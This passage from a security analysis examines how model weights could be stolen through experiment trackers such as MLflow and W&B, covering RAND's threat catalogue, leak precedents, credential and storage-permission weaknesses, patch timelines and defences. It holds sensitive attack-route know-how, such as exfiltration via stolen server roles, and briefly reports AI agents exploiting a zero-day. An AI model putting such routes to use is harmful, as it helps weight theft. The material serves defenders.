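Most of the evidence so far concerns ordinary companies that train or fine-tune models. Frontier laboratories, the few companies that train the most capable models, have far more to lose and spend far more on security. W&B has named OpenAI among its customers, so at least one frontier laboratory has used a commercial tracker. But a customer list doesn't show whether a laboratory keeps checkpoints in the product, links to them or sends only metrics, and the comparison above depends on which of these it does.

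RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) remains the main public catalogue of ways to steal weights. It lists 38 routes in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. None of the 38 is specific to trackers, but the report gives four critical MLflow flaws that became public in January 2024 as examples under "discovering existing vulnerabilities in the ML stack". Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific routes was very uncertain.

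Another of RAND's routes, which fits trackers at least as well, is to go after extra copies of the weights that nobody guards as closely as the main one. RAND's examples include training checkpoints left over by accident. A tracker that saves a checkpoint every few hundred steps and keeps the files of deleted runs routinely produces such copies.

RAND also defines five security levels, each aimed at a stronger attacker. The levels describe the protection needed, not what any company has done. Level 2, aimed at professional but opportunistic attackers, requires keeping weights on servers rather than local devices and monitoring copies across the organization. An MLflow server that lets any researcher download a checkpoint to a laptop does not meet Level 2.

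Level 3 is meant to defend against criminal syndicates and insiders. Authorized people may use the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard, and the code that touches the weights should contain as little outside software as possible. An all-in-one server fails both requirements, since file downloads are one of its main features and it depends on a long list of open-source packages. A hosted tracker would put an outside company's identity inside the security boundary. Of the three setups, only the records-only tracker is compatible with level 3, and only if the machines that load the weights don't trust the addresses they get from it.

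RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights extends the catalogue to 44 routes. It lists artifact repositories among the especially sensitive targets and warns that training checkpoints and abandoned code may contain secret methods. At its second level, it recommends sharing sensitive research only with people who need it. By default, however, MLflow's built-in login lets every user read every experiment.

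The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to RAND's level 3, while others have made no public commitment. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people must authorize access to its model weights and that it had begun to limit the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold them. If those controls cover every copy of the weights, a stolen tracker key shouldn't be enough to take a checkpoint.

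Security gaps are more likely around smaller models. RAND's security levels concentrate on research with large trained models, but a laboratory also trains thousands of small ones for experiments. Researchers may well handle these with ordinary tools, on machines that can also read larger checkpoints. A doctored small model on such a machine would pose the same risk as the spam classifier in the previous section, at a company whose other models are worth billions.

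### Whether anyone has stolen weights this way

As of December 2025, no theft of model weights by any route had been confirmed and publicly documented, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The published accounts of the 2026 attacks on MLflow servers and LiteLLM users describe stolen credentials, or attempts to steal them, but no copied checkpoints.

Weights have leaked without a break-in. In early 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the files publicly. In 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. In both cases the weights leaked through someone the owner had trusted with a copy, and an attacker with a stolen user key can pose as such a person.

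The closest precedent among machine-learning tools is Ray, a framework that spreads training jobs over many machines. Ray required no login by default, and its maintainers argued that users should run it only on closely controlled networks. JFrog reports that attackers exploited this on thousands of servers. RAND, which notes that many leading AI companies use Ray, says the flaws let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and mine cryptocurrency. So attackers have already been on machines that held models, though as far as is known, they mostly wanted computing power.

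The clean record is weak evidence, because a victim may never notice that its weights were copied. RAND says that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. A theft from a poorly monitored registry in 2024 or 2025 could easily still be unknown to its victim.

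Another, more reassuring explanation is that most thieves would find a company's fraud-detection model hard to sell and of little use without the company's data, while stolen cloud accounts bring in money at once. But a frontier model's weights would mostly attract states and well-funded competitors, which have the most reason to keep a successful theft quiet.

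## Which defences close which route

None of the usual protections for a tracker stops all four footholds, and some protect the server without making a checkpoint harder to copy. The table assumes an MLflow server that reads and writes a bucket of checkpoints with its own role.

| Protection | File read on the server | Stolen service identity | Stolen user key | Replaced model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
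| Login and private network | Keeps strangers out | Keeps strangers out | Little effect | Keeps strangers out |
| Service identity limited to certain paths | Stops fetches from other buckets | Protects everything except the tracker's own files | No effect | No effect |
| Separate read, write and list permissions | No effect | Little effect, since the server needs all three | Limits the damage under direct access | Can limit the theft to one model |
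| Short-lived credentials for each run | Leaves fewer keys to find | No effect, since a role's credentials already expire | Stops later use | Can limit the theft to the job's own files |
| Checkpoints outside the tracker | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, unless the thief also gets a login for the weights | Leaves it open |
| Transfer limits | No effect on small files such as keys | Can block use from other networks | Can block use from other networks | Slow or stop the copying |
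| Download logs | Rarely show it | Show the role, not the thief | Show the user's name | Show which job read the files |

### Login and network limits

A reverse proxy in front of MLflow checks each visitor's login before MLflow handles the request, so people who can't log in to the proxy can't exploit mistakes in MLflow's own permission checks. The proxy can also require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, which Hawkins recommends for everyone who works with training systems. A proxy or a VPN can also encrypt the connection, which is one reason MLflow recommends them for production servers. Without encryption, anyone who records the traffic can read the username and password, because the client sends them with every request.

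A training job can't enter a code from a phone, but MLflow's client can send a token instead of a username and password, and the proxy can issue tokens that expire. If the old username and password are still in the job's environment variables, the client sends those instead of the token, so a team that switches to tokens has to remove them.

MLflow also made its built-in login stricter in version 3.16.0, released on September 4, 2026. According to Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026), the login became "fail-closed", so the server refuses any request that has no permission rule. This addresses the cause of several gaps that researchers published earlier that year. The change apparently also locked ordinary users out of the web page until version 3.16.1 fixed that 13 days later. Version 3.16.1 also removed the default administrator password, about 11 months after a researcher reported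 it.

Researchers have to connect to a VPN and log in an extra time, and outside collaborators need accounts. A login would have kept strangers from reaching the webhook flaw of August 2026, but it doesn't stop someone who has stolen a working key.

### Limiting what each credential opens

Cloud providers let an administrator list the actions and paths that a role may use. If MLflow's role covers only MLflow's own folder, someone who steals the role's credentials can copy the checkpoints in that folder but nothing else. Researchers won't notice the limit until they want to use a new bucket and have to ask for access.

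A team can go further and run one MLflow server per project, each with its own role. A stolen role then gives access to only one project's checkpoints. But the team has more servers to patch, and researchers can't compare runs from different projects on one page. MLflow's newer workspaces separate experiments and models within a single server, but MLflow itself enforces that separation, so it doesn't restrict someone who has stolen the server's role.

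Splitting MLflow into a server for files and a server for records would have helped more in August 2026. The file server rejects every request that doesn't concern files, and the webhook feature runs on the records server. If the records server's role can't open the bucket, a forged request returns a credential that can't be used to copy weights. The file server needs a separate login in front of it, because it doesn't load the run records and so probably can't check who may open which experiment. According to MLflow, the web page can't contact a file server at a different address, so the administrator has to put both behind one proxy or people lose the download button.

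Reading, writing, listing and deleting are separate permissions in cloud storage, and few jobs need all of them. A training job mostly writes, and if it can't read older checkpoints, an attacker who takes over the training machine can't copy them. An evaluation job only needs to read. If it can read only the model it is testing, a malicious spam classifier can't give an attacker access to the company's main language model. Removing permission to list files adds less protection, because the tracker's records already contain the exact paths.

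These rules can break a run. A job that resumes training has to read its own last checkpoint, and a job with the wrong write permission may fail hours after it starts, when it first tries to save. A small test write at the start of each job reveals the permission error before those hours are lost.

MLflow 3.17.0 added separate permissions for runs, traces, saved models and model versions, and a rule that denies access. An administrator could presumably let a reviewer see an experiment's metrics but not its saved models. The new rules can't be limited to a single run, though, so they don't suit a team that wants to protect only its best checkpoint.

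#### Credentials that last for one run

Amazon's token service issues temporary credentials that last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, and the program that requests a credential can narrow its permissions. A job scheduler could therefore give each run a credential that can write only to that run's folder. The UK Ministry of Justice similarly limits each user of its MLflow server to the matching path in S3.

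If a thief acts at once, the credential's narrow scope matters more than its expiry time, because 12 hours at one gigabit per second is enough to copy a 140 GB checkpoint more than 30 times. Expiry helps when the thief acts later. The LiteLLM malware collected keys from many machines, and the attackers could keep an ordinary key for months before trying it, but a run's credential would have stopped working within a day.

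Long runs have to renew their credentials, and if a renewal fails, the team can lose a checkpoint. People who open old checkpoints in a notebook also have to request access each time. For tokens that people use themselves, Hawkins recommends expiry dates and, where possible, a separate account only for machine-learning systems.

### Keeping checkpoints outside the tracker

A tracker that stores only records closes every route except replacing a model file, because an attacker who can edit the records can still point a machine to a harmful file.

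MLflow can check the addresses of model sources against an optional pattern, but this helps only if the administrator writes the pattern carefully. According to MLflow, the server searches for the pattern anywhere in the address, so a pattern that doesn't mark the start of the address would also accept a longer address that contains the approved one. The server also applies the pattern to only one kind of request, so the machine that loads the model should check the address again. Since version 3.18.0, an administrator can also set MLflow to refuse models that include their own code, but then the team can't load its pickled models.

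This setup is less convenient for researchers than the others. They lose the download button and need a second login and a separate tool to fetch checkpoints. MLflow's clean-up command presumably can't delete files in an account that the server can't reach, so somebody has to remove old checkpoints separately.

### Transfer limits and alerts

The simplest limit is a bucket rule that accepts requests only from the company's networks. Hawkins recommends this kind of restriction for the storage behind the tracker, and W&B recommends it for its signed links. With the rule in place, a thief who steals the server's role credentials through a forged request can't use them from a computer outside those networks. People working from home need a VPN to download anything.

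An attacker on a machine inside the network can still copy the checkpoint there but then has to send it out of the network. A company can cap outgoing traffic, as Anthropic has begun to do for the systems that hold its weights, or set an alert for unusually large transfers.

Alerts that wait for a person are slow. The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) describes an intruder who got in through a flaw in Marimo, a notebook program for Python. Eight seconds later, before anyone could have read an alert, the intruder had reached an SSH bastion, a gateway machine for remote logins. Copying a large checkpoint takes longer, so an automatic rule has time to act. Suppose a rule suspends any account that has sent 20 GB out of the network. At one gigabit per second, it would stop a thief in less than three minutes, with one seventh of a 140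 GB checkpoint copied.

The same rule would suspend a researcher who had a good reason to take the file out, so the company needs a way to approve exceptions. The rule also works badly on machines that normally move a lot of data. If an evaluation machine reads 7 TB a day, one more 140 GB checkpoint adds only 2%.

### Logs that name a person or job

According to MLflow, sending all files through the tracking server makes access easier to secure and audit, although the bucket's log then shows only the server's role. With direct access, the log can show who made each request, but more machines hold credentials. Issuing separate credentials for each run avoids much of this trade-off, because the scheduler can put the run's ID in the session name, which Amazon records with each request.

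Hawkins advises sending the tracking server's web log to a central monitoring system, where an intruder on the server can't edit it. The recommended logging options are for the Gunicorn web server, but MLflow now uses Uvicorn by default. Hawkins's suggested search also looks for one download address, which may not match the requests that newer MLflow versions use for presigned links. An administrator should download a test model and check that the download appears in the search results.

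Access logs barely inconvenience researchers, although some may dislike a record of every file they open. Logging doesn't stop a theft, but without it the team may never learn which checkpoint someone took.

### Patching when attacks start within hours

MLflow's advisory for the webhook flaw, CVE-2026-64849, as reproduced by the security company Endor Labs, gives the dates of the first reports. The timeline below combines these dates with the other published ones.

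| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | A researcher reports the flaw to MLflow privately | 0 |
| June 26 | A second researcher describes it in a public issue | 14 |
| July 20 | GitHub reserves a CVE number | 38 |
| August 2 | The flaw becomes public, according to Cyber Daily | 51 |
| August 17 | The CVE record appears, and attacks begin within hours | 66 |
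| August 19 | CISA adds the flaw to its list of exploited flaws | 68 |
| September 4 | Version 3.16.0 closes four ways around the fix | 84 |

The MITRE record of August 17 lists 3.15.0 as the fixed version, so MLflow took at most 66 days to release a fix. That is reasonable for an open-source project and within the 90 days that researchers often allow. But attacks began within hours of the CVE record, and CISA's two-week deadline for federal agencies, reported by SecurityWeek, fell about 16 days after the first attacks.

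Attackers could read the public issue of June 26 for 52 days before the CVE record appeared. No published account describes attacks in that period, so attackers probably watch for new CVEs as defenders do. A team that followed MLflow's own advisories had 15 days' notice, while one that relied on a CVE feed had almost none.

The fix for one flaw can lead researchers to the next. According to INCIBE, the earlier webhook flaw became public on May 11, and the first private report of a way around its fix arrived 32 days later. After MLflow 3.15.0 came out, researchers reported four more ways around the check, using IPv6 addresses with an IPv4 address embedded in them. Teams on networks that use such addresses need 3.16.0 or later. The notes for 3.17.0 list at least 13 fixes with security advisory numbers. One corrected a permission check that had missed an alternative spelling of a field name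 that the server also accepted.

Keeping MLflow up to date takes work. According to Releasebot, MLflow released six versions between September 4 and November 4. Two of them, 3.17.0 and 3.18.0, require the administrator to back up the database and stop every program that writes to it. A team partway through a three-week training run has to interrupt its logging or postpone the upgrade.

Patching also can't stop an attack on a zero-day, a flaw that has no fix yet. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (November 2026) reported that AI agents had used one to get full control of a machine running MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images.

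When attacks begin within hours, an administrator should first cut off outside access to the server, which takes minutes, and then upgrade. Patching still matters because attackers exploit old flaws for years and it is the only measure here that removes the flaw. For the first few days, though, a team depends on its login, its network and the limits on its server's role.

### Self-hosted and vendor-hosted trackers

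A vendor can patch faster than most research groups, but it also gains some access to the customer's files.

| Question | Self-hosted MLflow | MLflow hosted by Amazon | W&B's shared cloud with the customer's bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who patches the server? | The team | AWS, within the versions it supports | W&B |
| Who holds the storage credential? | The team's server | AWS's server, through a role in the customer's account | W&B, which signs links with its own identity |
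| What could a breach at the vendor expose? | Nothing directly, but a doctored release could reach the server | Whatever the role can open | Run records and the files in the bucket |

Vendors have sometimes spared their customers an urgent upgrade. For example, MLflow's first serious file-read flaw didn't affect the managed services of Databricks and Microsoft. But customers of a hosted service may never hear that they should replace a stolen secret, as the ZenML role flaw showed.

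AWS's *Accelerate generative AI development using managed MLflow on Amazon SageMaker AI* explains that a new MLflow app gets the latest version that AWS supports. In late 2026 that was 3.16, which has the webhook fixes but not the finer permissions of 3.17.0. Customers can choose the version for AWS's other type of hosted MLflow, a tracking server, so choosing an old version could leave an old flaw open.

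AWS also instructs customers to give the tracking server's role "AmazonS3FullAccess permissions". This ready-made policy allows every action on every bucket in the account, so checkpoints moved to a second bucket in the same account would still be exposed to the tracker. A narrower role would probably work, since the server mainly needs one bucket, but the customer would have to test it. Keeping the checkpoints in a separate AWS account is safer, because that account has to grant access explicitly.

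Amazon's hosted MLflow limits downloads to 200 MB, far less than a large checkpoint, so researchers have to fetch big files directly from the bucket with their own credentials. The limit doesn't slow a thief who has the server's role, because that role also gives direct access to the bucket.

A W&B customer can cut off access to its bucket as soon as it learns of a breach, but it depends on W&B to announce one. Customers that keep only run records in W&B would lose those records but not their weights. A hosted tracker is probably safer than a self-hosted one for a small team with nobody to apply patches. A team with valuable checkpoints can use a hosted tracker for its records and store the weights where the vendor has no access.

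### Where the published advice differs

IBM's and JFrog's recommendations address different attackers. Hawkins, at IBM, writes mainly about attackers who already have a valid login, and so covers accounts, storage permissions, logs and old files. JFrog focuses on attackers who can run code. It recommends turning off registries, pipelines and model serving if they aren't needed, running the rest in separate containers, requiring a login, and using file formats that can't run code. For teams that must load riskier formats, it recommends scanning the files first. None of JFrog's recommendations covers storage permissions, so a team could follow them all and still have a server whose role gives access to every checkpoint.

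MLflow's maintainers and JFrog disagree about how well a private network protects a server. The maintainers leave it to administrators to decide who can reach the server, while JFrog called a similar condition from the makers of Ray "an unreasonable requirement" because few teams can enforce it. JFrog seems right about most companies, since an attacker can reach the server through one infected laptop on the network. ClearML's documentation warns that a secure installation takes extra steps.

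AWS advises granting full S3 access, while Hawkins advises restricting it, which is better for protecting weights. MLflow warns that with proxied access, everyone who can use the server gets access to the artifacts the server's role can open. W&B's guidance on its signed links covers which networks may use them and which logs record them.

Hawkins also advises deleting artifacts that nobody needs, which helps against all four footholds. On MLflow, that means deleting the run and also running the clean-up command. A team that keeps three of its 50 checkpoints reduces what a thief can copy from 7 TB to 420 GB, but those three will usually include the best one.
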